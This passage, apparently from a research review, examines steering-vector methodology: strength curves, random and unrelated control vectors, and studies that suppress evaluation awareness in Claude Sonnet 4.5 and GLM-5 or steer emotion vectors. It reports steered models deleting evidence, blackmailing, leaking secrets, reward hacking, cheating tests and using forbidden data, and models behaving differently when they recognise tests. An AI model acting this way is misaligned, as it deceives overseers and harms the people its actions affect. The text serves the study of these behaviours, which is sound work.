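Geometry did not predict the shifts in required strength. In the five cases tested, activation norms were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent format, so a given coefficient was a larger push relative to the activations. That would explain why most models needed less strength, but not why Llama needed more. A prediction from the cosine formula above failed in three of five cases, and also had the wrong sign for Llama. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that it would need more strength as an agent, but it needed less. Researchers therefore have to measure the curve in each agent to find the right strength.

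Curve fitting can misplace the midpoint when a strong intervention makes the text incoherent. In one OLMo-2-7B test, the measured response in the agent fell from 0.23 at a strength of 30 to 0.01 at 43 because the text had broken down. At 43, none of the 200 chat answers and only two of the agent answers were coherent. An S-shaped curve cannot fit such a fall. The fitted curves put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the one for chat, but the halfway points read directly from the data put it 3.6 units below. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

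Some curves have no usable midpoint. With one kind of prompt, Gupta and Shenk's probe gave Gemma2-2B a 93% probability of a long horizon before any steering, so no steering strength could raise the probability from below 50% to above it.

An early version of Pinto's study also compares addition with ablation in Qwen2.5-7B. When the two methods were matched for their effect in chat, the gain ratio was 1.50 for addition and 0.93 for ablation, the latter indistinguishable from no change. Moving from chat to the agent increased the effect of addition by 20.1 percentage points more than that of ablation (interval 13.4 to 26.8). In Llama the difference was 8.0 points, and its interval barely excluded zero.

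Pinto takes this as evidence of a mechanism specific to addition. The methods clearly behaved differently, but standard ablation has no coefficient to vary, so it gives one point instead of a curve. If the agent format only made the model more sensitive to added vectors, adding a vector at moderate strength would have a larger effect, while ablation might already have had its full effect. Removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the component would produce a dose-response curve for ablation and make the comparison more informative.

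### Control curves and both signs

Controls need the same search over strengths as the steering vector, just as they do over layers. Pinto describes an experiment by Agarwal in which steering had a 71% success rate at the best strength for each pair of models, but an average effect of −0.004 at one fixed strength. Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the success rate.

Chawla and Dhiman tested their chosen neuron and a random one across a range of positive and negative doses. With the chosen neuron, the character generally became more distant up to a dose of 0.4. At 0.5, distance stopped rising and coherence fell, so the replies became vaguer instead of colder. With the random neuron, distance mostly stayed near the unsteered level, but at −0.5 the text collapsed, while the chosen neuron's text remained coherent. Testing only at that dose would have compared a working intervention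 with a broken one. The sweep used only one random neuron and 12 replies per dose, too few to show whether such a collapse is typical.

Pinto's study tests at least five random directions at every strength in both settings. It does not subtract the random directions' effects from its main curves. When Pinto subtracted their average as a check, most results kept their sign, but OLMo-2-7B's shift on requests it would normally refuse grew from −5.5 to −8.3. Subtracting control curves can therefore change the estimated potency as well as the apparent size of an effect.

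Testing both signs makes it possible to split an effect in two. Let Δ(s) be the change from the unsteered score at coefficient s:

part that reverses with the sign = [Δ(s) − Δ(−s)]/2

part common to both signs = [Δ(s) + Δ(−s)]/2

For Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector, the part of the effect that reversed with the vector's sign was about 4.07, and the part common to both signs was 0.17. Raj's hallucination vector raised the free-text score with either sign, and its effect had almost no reversing part.

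This split can mislead when the score starts near the limit of its scale. In Chawla and Dhiman's dialogues, unsteered replies averaged 1.58 for distance on a scale that starts at 1. A dose of 0.3 raised the average by 1.71. A dose of −0.3 lowered it by 0.11 and could not have lowered it by more than 0.58. Under the formulas, 0.80 of the 1.71-point rise counts as general disturbance, though much of that may come from the limit of the scale. A starting point near the middle of the scale avoids this problem.

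Adding and subtracting the same steering vector can also change an activation's direction and length by different amounts. If an activation has norm 100 and a cosine of −0.3 to the steering vector, adding the vector at norm 50 turns the activation by 29 degrees and shortens it to 97, while subtracting the vector turns it by 23 degrees and lengthens it to 124. The two signs can therefore have unequal effects even if the network responds only to the steering direction. Random vectors also need to be tested with both signs, since each has its own angle to the activation.

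### From a curve to a goal

A monotonic curve supports the claim that the intervention caused the result, but it is weak evidence of a goal change because many other changes also grow with strength. A vector that pushes a model toward the letter A will push it harder at a higher coefficient. An edit that damages a chess program will make it lose more games as the edit grows, whether or not the program now aims to lose.

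A goal change can still produce a non-monotonic curve, because a system with a new goal would stop reaching it once the intervention destroyed its ability to plan. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban vectors worked best at intermediate strengths, and the maze vector that drew the mouse to the top-right corner sent it elsewhere at a coefficient of 20. A fall in the behaviour is more informative if coherence and unrelated skills hold up, since general damage is then a less likely cause. The researcher would then have to explain why a stronger goal produced less of the behaviour, for instance because the vector also carries a second concept that dominates at high strengths.

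Graded strengths are better used to measure what the system will give up. If the coefficient controls how much an agent values reaching a corner, the agent should accept longer detours as the coefficient rises, and only shorter ones when the sign is reversed. The researcher would plot the longest detour the agent accepts at each strength instead of the share of successful runs.

A bias towards one path could also lengthen the detour the agent accepts, so the test needs mazes in which the same detour ends at a wall the agent can see. A biased agent would still take the detour, but an agent that valued the corner would have no reason to.

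## Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which it may state in an answer or only represent internally. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Running more tests does not rule this out, because the model may recognise those too. With steering, researchers can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested while keeping the scenario the same, then check whether it still behaves well.

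This works only if the vector weakens the model's recognition that it is being evaluated and nothing else that keeps it well behaved. A vector that also weakened the model's ethical restraint would produce the same result.

### Fourteen vectors and a hundred honeypots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment of this kind, run before the model's release that September. The researchers used 100 artificial scenarios called honeypots, which give the model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, Claude plays a company assistant that has leaked proprietary techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let Claude delete the evidence without leaving a log.

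Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios, but in over 80% of them its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of scenarios.

The researchers gathered 14 vectors that they suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other six came from less systematic searches and had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four vectors were contrastive, each made from a single pair of prompts. One pair contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one, and another contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having a conversation.

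They then inhibited each of the 14 vectors by adding it with a negative sign at every token position. Inhibiting any one of them significantly reduced how often Claude mentioned a test. Inhibiting some also led to misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though for most of the vectors the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Inhibiting ten random SAE features, scaled to the same norm as the other SAE features, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

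In the leak scenario, unsteered Claude refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector inhibited, Claude worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that evaluation awareness can influence the model even when the model doesn't mention it.

Results varied between tests:

| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, vectors inhibited | Claude Sonnet 4 |
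|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

The financial-crimes test serves as a rough control. Claude rarely mentioned a test there, so suppressing its awareness should have had less effect. The null result is consistent with this, but also with Claude behaving well there under almost any disturbance. The research-sabotage result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because Claude always mentioned a test, yet inhibiting the vectors produced only one or a few misaligned actions in 50.

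A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training reacted more strongly to the suppression, and its rate of misaligned actions sometimes rose above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also became better behaved for other reasons. It adds that the effect does not require strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

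### What the ten random features rule out

The random features help test whether a few misaligned actions under strong steering might have come from steering in any direction, rather than from suppressing evaluation awareness. This was a serious possibility because Korznikov and colleagues had just shown that random vectors can make models comply with requests they normally refuse. SAE features are also a better choice than ordinary random vectors because the model's activations actually vary along them.

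But Anthropic matched norms only for the SAE features, scaling each one, random or not, to a fixed multiple of the average activation norm at its layer. It multiplied the four contrastive vectors by one shared coefficient, so a vector with twice the original norm changed the activations by twice as much. The file-deletion example comes from one of these contrastive vectors, and no random control was matched to its norm.

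The comparison also has only ten controls, so the rank test cannot give any single vector a p-value below 1/11. The highest rate among the 14 vectors is even weaker evidence, because it is the best of 14. If all 24 vectors, including the controls, were equivalent, the highest rate overall would come from the group of 14 with probability 14/24.

Comparing the groups makes better use of the controls. Suppose five of the ten evaluation features caused at least one misaligned action and none of the random features did. If the 20 features were interchangeable, the chance that all five would belong to the evaluation group is

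C(10,5)/C(20,5) = 252/15,504 ≈ 1.6%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That would be decent evidence that the evaluation features as a group differ from random ones, but weaker than the figure suggests, since features labelled "fantasy / fiction" and "fictional / hypothetical" are hardly independent draws.

A feature that causes misaligned actions 3% of the time would cause none in 100 scenarios about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. The ten zeros together show that the average random feature has very little effect, but they don't show that every random feature has less effect than an evaluation vector with a rate of 1% or 2%.

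Anthropic tuned the steering strength ad hoc, looking for the largest observable effects that did not seriously degrade the output. It steered the random features at the strength that suited the evaluation features, which is the same problem described earlier for layers. A classifier also removed garbled transcripts from the analysis. If a vector garbled 20 of 100 transcripts and seven of the remaining 80 showed misaligned actions, the rate would be 8.75% of the readable transcripts but 7% of all transcripts. Publishing the number of dropped transcripts for each vector, including the random ones, would show how much this filtering affects the rates. Anthropic calls for more systematic ways to measure degradation and set the strength.

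The control features also aren't matched to the evaluation features by activity level. The researchers chose four of the evaluation features because they had become more active on tests like these. Subtracting an active feature removes something the model was using, whereas subtracting an inactive one pushes the activation backwards along a direction where it had been near zero. Features that are just as active on the honeypots but concern something else, such as the layout of emails, would be a closer match.

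It is also hard to rule out that steering made the model less capable. In the file-deletion transcript, Claude did not reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the vector may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may just have degraded its reasoning. Removing garbled text does not test for degraded reasoning, because a model can write clean tool calls while reasoning badly.

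### A second concept in the same vector

Anthropic also notes that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. Inhibiting it would then weaken both, and the misaligned actions would be weak evidence about awareness. Anthropic cannot rule this out but considers it less likely, because its prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the SAE features do not seem to be about ethics.

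The "fake or suspicious content" feature may not be specific to evaluation awareness. The honeypots contain many hidden payments, falsified records and gaps in logging, so a feature that responds to suspicious content could help Claude notice that the scenario is artificial, or that somebody is committing fraud. In the second case, inhibiting the feature would make Claude less able to notice part of the scenario itself. One test would be an ordinary office task that contains a fraudulent invoice but no sign of an evaluation. If inhibiting the feature made Claude pay the invoice, the feature would not be specific to tests.

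Anthropic also checked, without steering, whether the four features that had grown during training predicted which of 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. This suggests that the features are related to the model's natural behaviour, but the correlation cannot show whether they matter through awareness of tests or through suspicion of wrongdoing.

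### The multi-turn audits

The second experiment used longer interactions, in which another AI model, the auditor, invented a scenario, played the other parts over several turns and helped to flag concerning behaviour. Anthropic ran 50 of these audits per condition at a lower steering strength, because the strength used on the honeypots degraded the steered model too much.

Inhibiting several of the vectors reduced mentions of a test and increased behaviour that the auditor flagged as misaligned. Inhibiting either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real contrast increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The largest effects were well outside the range that random SAE features produced at the same strength. No intervention made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

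In one audit, Claude had to train a content filter and could improve its score by using private data marked "do not use". It left the data out when unsteered, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. Claude evidently understood the rule, so a failure to notice the wrongdoing cannot explain this case.

In the audits, Claude misbehaved by passively complying with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. It did not start pursuing misaligned goals unprompted. This looks more like weaker resistance than a new goal.

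The model also tended to behave in more concerning ways in settings where it mentioned a test less often, although the trend was noisy. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. An internal representation may both lead the model to mention a test and restrain its behaviour, or writing "this is a test" may itself restrain what the model does next. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations without steering by deleting such sentences as the model writes them and letting it continue.

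The misalignment rate depended on the vector, ranging from zero to 9% at a strength chosen to make effects visible, and the experiment doesn't identify which vector, if any, reproduces Claude's behaviour outside tests. It therefore can't support later accounts that treat the 8% as Claude's true rate of misalignment, which they say the tests had concealed.

### A vector about a bookshelf

Random SAE features cannot show what a contrastive vector on an irrelevant subject would do. In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested this by repeating Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a large model whose weights are public. The team had already seen signs that GLM-5 behaves differently when it recognises a honeypot.

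The team used a scenario in which an AI agent with access to company email has an opportunity for blackmail. They steered all layers simultaneously and checked the model's mathematics and tool use to make sure the steering had not broken the model. Some of the vectors came from contrasts between evaluation and deployment, and others came from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

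The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness did. Its effect also depended on its sign. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, GLM-5 did not blackmail anyone and often stated that it was in an evaluation.

The bookshelf vector would have passed the sign-reversal control, and it might well have a larger effect than random vectors. But those results would not show that GLM-5's ethical behavior depends on the concept of bookshelves.

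The result also weakens Anthropic's argument against bundling. The sentences about the book do not refer to good or bad behaviour either, but the vector built from them still changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, so prompts that leave out such behaviour do not guarantee a vector that has no effect on it.

One likely reason is that the vector came from a single pair of sentences, with no averaging to cancel accidental differences. The two sentences differ by one word, but the activations can reflect many effects of that word, including how common the phrase is and what kind of text might come next. Anthropic's four contrastive vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came from single pairs.

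The result is weaker evidence against the broader claim that awareness restrains the model. Steering towards the top shelf increased statements about being in an evaluation and eliminated blackmail, as one would expect if that claim is true and the bookshelf vector happens to affect awareness. In that case the vector is mislabelled, but awareness still affects blackmail. Alternatively, the vector may affect blackmail and awareness separately. To help distinguish these explanations, one could measure the bookshelf vector's component along the evaluation vector, remove it and steer again.

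Other results do not fit a simple link between evaluation awareness and misbehaviour. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength. Some steering also made GLM-5 less likely to state that it was in an evaluation and, in the runs where it did not state this, less likely to misbehave. If awareness were the only thing keeping the model from misbehaving, reducing it should not have made misbehaviour less likely in those runs.

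The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. It also tried vectors meant to make the model think a test has a different purpose, such as measuring capability instead of safety. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors that suppressed awareness altogether.

### Controls built by the same recipe

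A single bookshelf vector shows that there is a problem but not how large it is. Measuring that takes many unrelated vectors:

1. Write a large number of sentence pairs about neutral subjects, with the same length and format as the evaluation pair.
2. Build each vector from the same token position and layers, using the same number of pairs.
3. Scale each one to the norm of the evaluation vector at every layer.
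4. Choose each control's sign by tossing a coin before seeing any results, since neither shelf is the natural positive side.
5. Measure misaligned actions and mentions of a test for every vector, and rank the evaluation vector on both.

The fourth step matters because a researcher who tries both signs of a control vector and reports the larger effect gives the control two chances to produce one. Only one sign of the evaluation vector is expected to suppress awareness, so each control should also be tested with only one sign.

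Control vectors built from neutral subjects may still be too weak a test. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu, 2026) compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival target. One vector was for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by the rules they follow, and the other was for utilitarianism, which judges them by the welfare they produce. Asking a model in the prompt to apply one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but steering with either vector moved both scores in the same way. The two vectors shared most of their direction, and Xu interprets the shared part as a request to apply some ethical framework, regardless of which one. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones shared much less of their direction and had separate effects.

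Vectors meant to represent evaluation awareness might instead represent fiction, hypothetical situations or simulations. A model could recognise that a scenario is invented without concluding that anyone is assessing its conduct. Anthropic used vectors for fiction and hypotheticals as further ways to suppress evaluation awareness, but could equally have used them to test this alternative explanation. If they have the same effects as the evaluation-awareness vectors, both sets may be changing the model's sense that the situation is unreal.

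A steering vector that runs from evaluation to deployment may miss part of what the researcher wants to remove, because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a note that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, whereas a note about deployment had a much weaker effect. Steering vectors changed the marker's rate less effectively than prompts did.

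Researchers can also test the method on a model if they already know how it behaves outside tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, optional notes about data types in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as though it were deployed. Type hints have no moral content, so a vector that only weakened the model's ethics would not have removed them. A vector that disrupted the model more generally might have, since optional notation is easy to drop, so this kind of test still needs random vectors as controls.

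### When behaviour moves more than awareness

If a vector changes behaviour by suppressing evaluation awareness, awareness should fall at least as clearly as behaviour changes, but in two other experiments it did not.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) built a vector from 16 pairs of prompts, such as a statement that the model is deployed and a statement that it is being tested. Steering away from evaluation clearly reduced refusals (p < 0.0001), but the fall in statements about being tested was less certain (p = 0.073). Changing selected neurons suppressed those statements far more at a similar refusal rate. Awareness and refusal can evidently change separately, and this vector seems to have affected refusal at least as much as awareness.

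*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering evaluation awareness in both directions. Suppressing awareness did not make either of two models more inclined to self-preservation, although it should have if they had been hiding that tendency during tests. But in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, only 0.8% of unsteered responses contained words suggesting awareness, so there was little visible awareness to suppress.

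Steering Nemotron towards awareness lowered its self-preservation score by 16.8 points, from 56.7% to 39.9%, while responses with awareness keywords rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. If the vector had worked only through awareness the model put into words, the score would have fallen by only about 4.4 points, even if every newly aware response had switched from self-preserving to not. The other 12 or so points came from unstated awareness, phrases the keyword search missed, or a direct effect of the vector on self-preservation. Steering with a bookshelf vector at the same strength would give some idea of how large the direct effect could be.

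### Later Claude system cards

Anthropic kept using the method on later models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card in which one steering vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though not above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects" on both awareness and behaviour. The comparison is again with random controls, and the bookshelf vector might have passed it too. The conclusion also rests on the evaluation vector that worked best, which is a reason for caution.

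Anthropic has also developed ways to detect evaluation awareness without suppressing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe activations in ordinary language. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed evaluation awareness that did not appear in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts.

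For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in autumn 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the strength of the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that the system card contains little about how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

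A judge that sees signs of awareness before a cautious choice may connect the two even when the model would have made the same choice anyway. Testing whether awareness affected the choice requires an intervention, with all the problems above. One possible control for the judge's bias is to replace the readouts with ones from another transcript. If the judge still connected awareness to the choice in a third of cases, most of the 43% would be uninformative.

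Changing the prompt is a cruder intervention, but its content is visible. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a programming task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. This intervention also combines two concepts, because the line mentions behaviour as well as testing and may remind the model to behave. A line saying that the benchmark measures speed would separate the two. The post presents the result as tentative.

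### Steering towards an automated grader

In 2026, a different group of researchers studied whether a model is affected by who will grade its work. They built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that a script would check its answer and in the other that a person would evaluate it. They added the vector at layer 36 at every token position.

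Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill or to leak company secrets in simulated scenarios, and lowered its score on TruthfulQA. Steering towards the human grader mostly had the opposite effects. In a text-based adventure game, the model became more violent and power-seeking but less deceptive as it was steered further towards the script. The researchers think that automated grading may bring out a different persona, in which the model treats its situation as a game to exploit.

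The published results did not include random or unrelated vectors. One reader suggested a contrast between "top shelf" and "bottom shelf" as a baseline, and the researchers agreed that they should run such baselines. Another reader noticed that the prompts differed in both grader and criterion, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. They rebuilt the vector from 48 tasks that varied the grader and the criterion separately, and added a random Gaussian vector of equal norm. The table gives results at a strength of 0.3, first with the negative sign, which pointed towards human grading in the original vector, and then with the positive.

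| Vector | Killing | Leaking | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Grader only (machine or human) | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Criterion only (correctness or quality) | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random Gaussian | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

On tasks with a flawed grading rule, the reward-hacking gap measures how much the model satisfies the rule at the expense of a good answer. The gap was almost the same for both signs of the random vector, but differed by 27 points between the two signs of the original vector. This is good evidence that the original direction matters for reward hacking.

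For leaking, however, reversing the random vector changed the rate by 46 percentage points, compared with 58 for the original vector. At a strength of 0.1, reversing either vector changed the rate by 16 points. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 runs per setting. If so, sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a 46-point gap. The model's decision to leak seems to respond strongly to directions with no particular meaning. One random vector is not enough to show whether a 46-point change is typical.

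The same control can therefore support a claim about one behaviour and undermine a claim about another, so researchers need a separate null distribution for each behaviour they measure.

The vector named after automated grading combined a grader component and a criterion component, and separating them also changed the interpretation. The criterion alone reproduced most of the original effect on leaking, and the grader alone did not. The reverse was true for reward hacking. On a set of personality questions, the two components had opposite effects on power-seeking. The unsteered model scored 19, the grader component raised this to 42, and the criterion component lowered it to 13, while the random vector gave 24.

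Comparing the vector with a direction for ethics would not have revealed any of this. The original vector had a cosine of only 0.018 with a contrast between ruthless and ethical behaviour, yet it changed the rate of killing. A low cosine with the obvious second concept is therefore weak evidence that steering with a vector will leave related behaviour unchanged. The reader who ran these tests described the work as somewhat rushed.

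To examine the two ends of their contrast separately, the original researchers then built a vector from prompts that mentioned a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering away from the human grader did not increase misalignment in the simulated scenarios, so the original effect probably came from the automated end of the contrast. Researchers could run the same check on evaluation vectors, because steering away from "testing" may not have the same effect as steering towards "a real conversation".

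### When a model may notice the steering

All these experiments assume that the model does not recognise the steering itself, which may be false for capable models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers injected the vector for a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes report the injection and name the concept.

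A vector that made the model say yes to everything would give the same result. The researchers therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at the strength used in the main experiments.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated such tests on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models could have other explanations. Shiller leaves open whether the strongest proprietary models are different, since outsiders cannot run these tests on them.

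Even occasional detection of the intervention could bias a study of evaluation awareness. Ordinary users cannot alter a model's activations, so a model that notices an alteration has good reason to suspect an experiment. The vector would then give the model a new sign of a test while removing another. If the model behaved better as a result, the researchers would underestimate how much its good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

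Matching norms does not solve this, because a model may detect a meaningful concept more easily than a random direction of the same length. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, even random features made the model mention tests less often, so noticing the steering cannot have made it voice much more suspicion, though its unstated suspicion could still have increased.

Researchers can look for unstated evaluation awareness with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Ivanov's page includes a system-card passage in which Anthropic used one to estimate this awareness in the blackmail scenario while inhibiting the testing-versus-conversation vector. This checks whether the intervention had its intended effect, which most steering experiments assume from the vector's label. But the oracle reads the activations the researchers altered, so subtracting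 a testing vector could lower its estimate directly, even if the rest of the model still treated the situation as a test.

A behavioural check avoids that circularity. In separate runs, researchers could apply each vector at the strength used in the experiment and ask the model whether its processing seems unusual. They could also ask unrelated questions to measure any general tendency to say yes, then compare each evaluation vector with controls that the model detects equally often. The runs have to be separate because asking the model about its processing would reveal that it was part of an experiment.

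## Emotion vectors and blackmail

Steering with emotion vectors has produced some of the largest reported changes in how often a model behaves harmfully. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that a vector for desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone, and a vector for calm made it less likely. The researchers built vectors for many emotions by the same method, so each can serve as a control for the others. But the vectors may represent the situations in which people tend to have those emotions, rather than the emotions themselves.

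### 171 vectors from short stories

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the recipe while repeating it on Gemma 2 27B:

1. Have Claude write 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories, without using the emotion's name.
2. Run the model under study on each story and average its activations from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear.
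3. Average these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Find the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half of the variance, and remove them from every vector.

Every emotion appears with the same topics, so differences between topics cancel, and the third step removes whatever all emotional stories share. But plots still differ between emotions. A desperate character is usually running out of time or options, so the "desperate" vector may represent that predicament as well as the emotion.

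The vectors also overlap. In Gemma, one direction accounted for 26.7% of the variation among them and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. The figures for Claude were about 27% and 0.81. Hollowell did not test steering.

### Changing the rate of blackmail

In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does.

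Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. They do not give the steering strengths or the number of runs. Steering away from calm produced especially extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

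The anger vector had an inverted-U effect on blackmail. At moderate strength it increased blackmail, but at high strength Claude exposed the affair to the entire company instead, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail fell because another harmful act replaced it, whereas inverted-U curves often reflect incoherent text. Counting only blackmail would therefore make the strongest dose of anger look like an improvement.

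Anthropic found similar effects of desperation and calm on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Steering towards calm reduced cheating, while steering away from it increased cheating, with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed.

### Emotions as controls for one another

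Reducing nervousness raised the blackmail rate, which is the opposite of what would happen if any unpleasant emotion made the model more likely to blackmail. Anthropic suggests that less nervousness removed the model's hesitation. General disturbance also would not easily explain why calm and desperation had opposite effects, or why the same pattern appeared on a second kind of task.

But all these controls are emotion vectors. Anthropic's summary of the study mentions no random vectors, no vectors for unrelated subjects and no coherence scores for the blackmail runs. Vectors for unrelated subjects matter as controls because the bookshelf vector changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail. A similar control for this study would use the same 100 topics and four steps, but vary the weather in the stories instead of the characters' emotions.

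The effects of the 171 emotion vectors could also serve as a null distribution, and the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/171, or about 0.6%. As with the shuffled-label controls, a vector for an emotion similar to desperation could match the desperation vector's effect without casting doubt on that effect.

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared emotion vectors with random ones. They built the emotion vectors from labelled online comments and used them to steer two small Qwen models as these judged whether texts were positive or negative. The raw valence vector had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions of equal norm. After they removed the main directions of neutral text from the vector, as in the fourth step above, it had more effect than all 50. Judgements of sentiment should be easy to shift with an emotion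 vector, so the raw vector's result is a reason not to assume that emotion vectors have more effect than random ones.

Attempts to reproduce the blackmail result in open models have given less clear results. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma4-31B, ran each condition 100 times, with a steering coefficient of 0.05. The model blackmailed in 82 runs when steered towards calm, 86 without steering, 89 when steered towards desperation and 91 when steered away from calm. This order matches the prediction, but four conditions with the same underlying blackmail rate would match it by chance one time in twelve. The largest gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, and the high rate without steering left little room for an increase.

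An experiment on Gemma 3 12B found a larger effect with a vector built from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation in a calm and a desperate tone. Steering towards calm cut blackmail from 67% to 13%, and every response stayed coherent. With about 15 runs per condition, this fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008). Steering towards desperation raised blackmail to 80%, a difference of only about two runs.

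The random controls in that experiment could not show whether the effect on blackmail was specific. The researcher tested four random vectors, only at twice this strength, and all four made the model write nonsense. None of those runs contained blackmail, but that would be true of any vector that made the output incoherent. With the calm vector at the same doubled strength, 73% of responses were coherent and none contained blackmail. This shows that the calm direction disrupts the model much less than random ones do.

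### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that two hypotheses fit most of Anthropic's results. One is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The other is that it represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Under this second hypothesis, a vector built from emotional stories partly captures these features, because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with the vector works through that overlap and fails where the emotion does not match the situational features.

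The model sounded composed when it cheated under desperation. Peiris argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, more of it should have made the model sound desperate. But an internal state can affect a choice without affecting tone, which is how Anthropic interprets the same result.

A second argument uses an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, tried to prove an unprovable inequality. Activation along the "desperate" vector rose with each failure and fell when the model settled for a trivial case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it presented a false proof. Peiris finds this odd behavior for emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people can also feel relieved by a wrong answer, so the episode does little to distinguish between the hypotheses.

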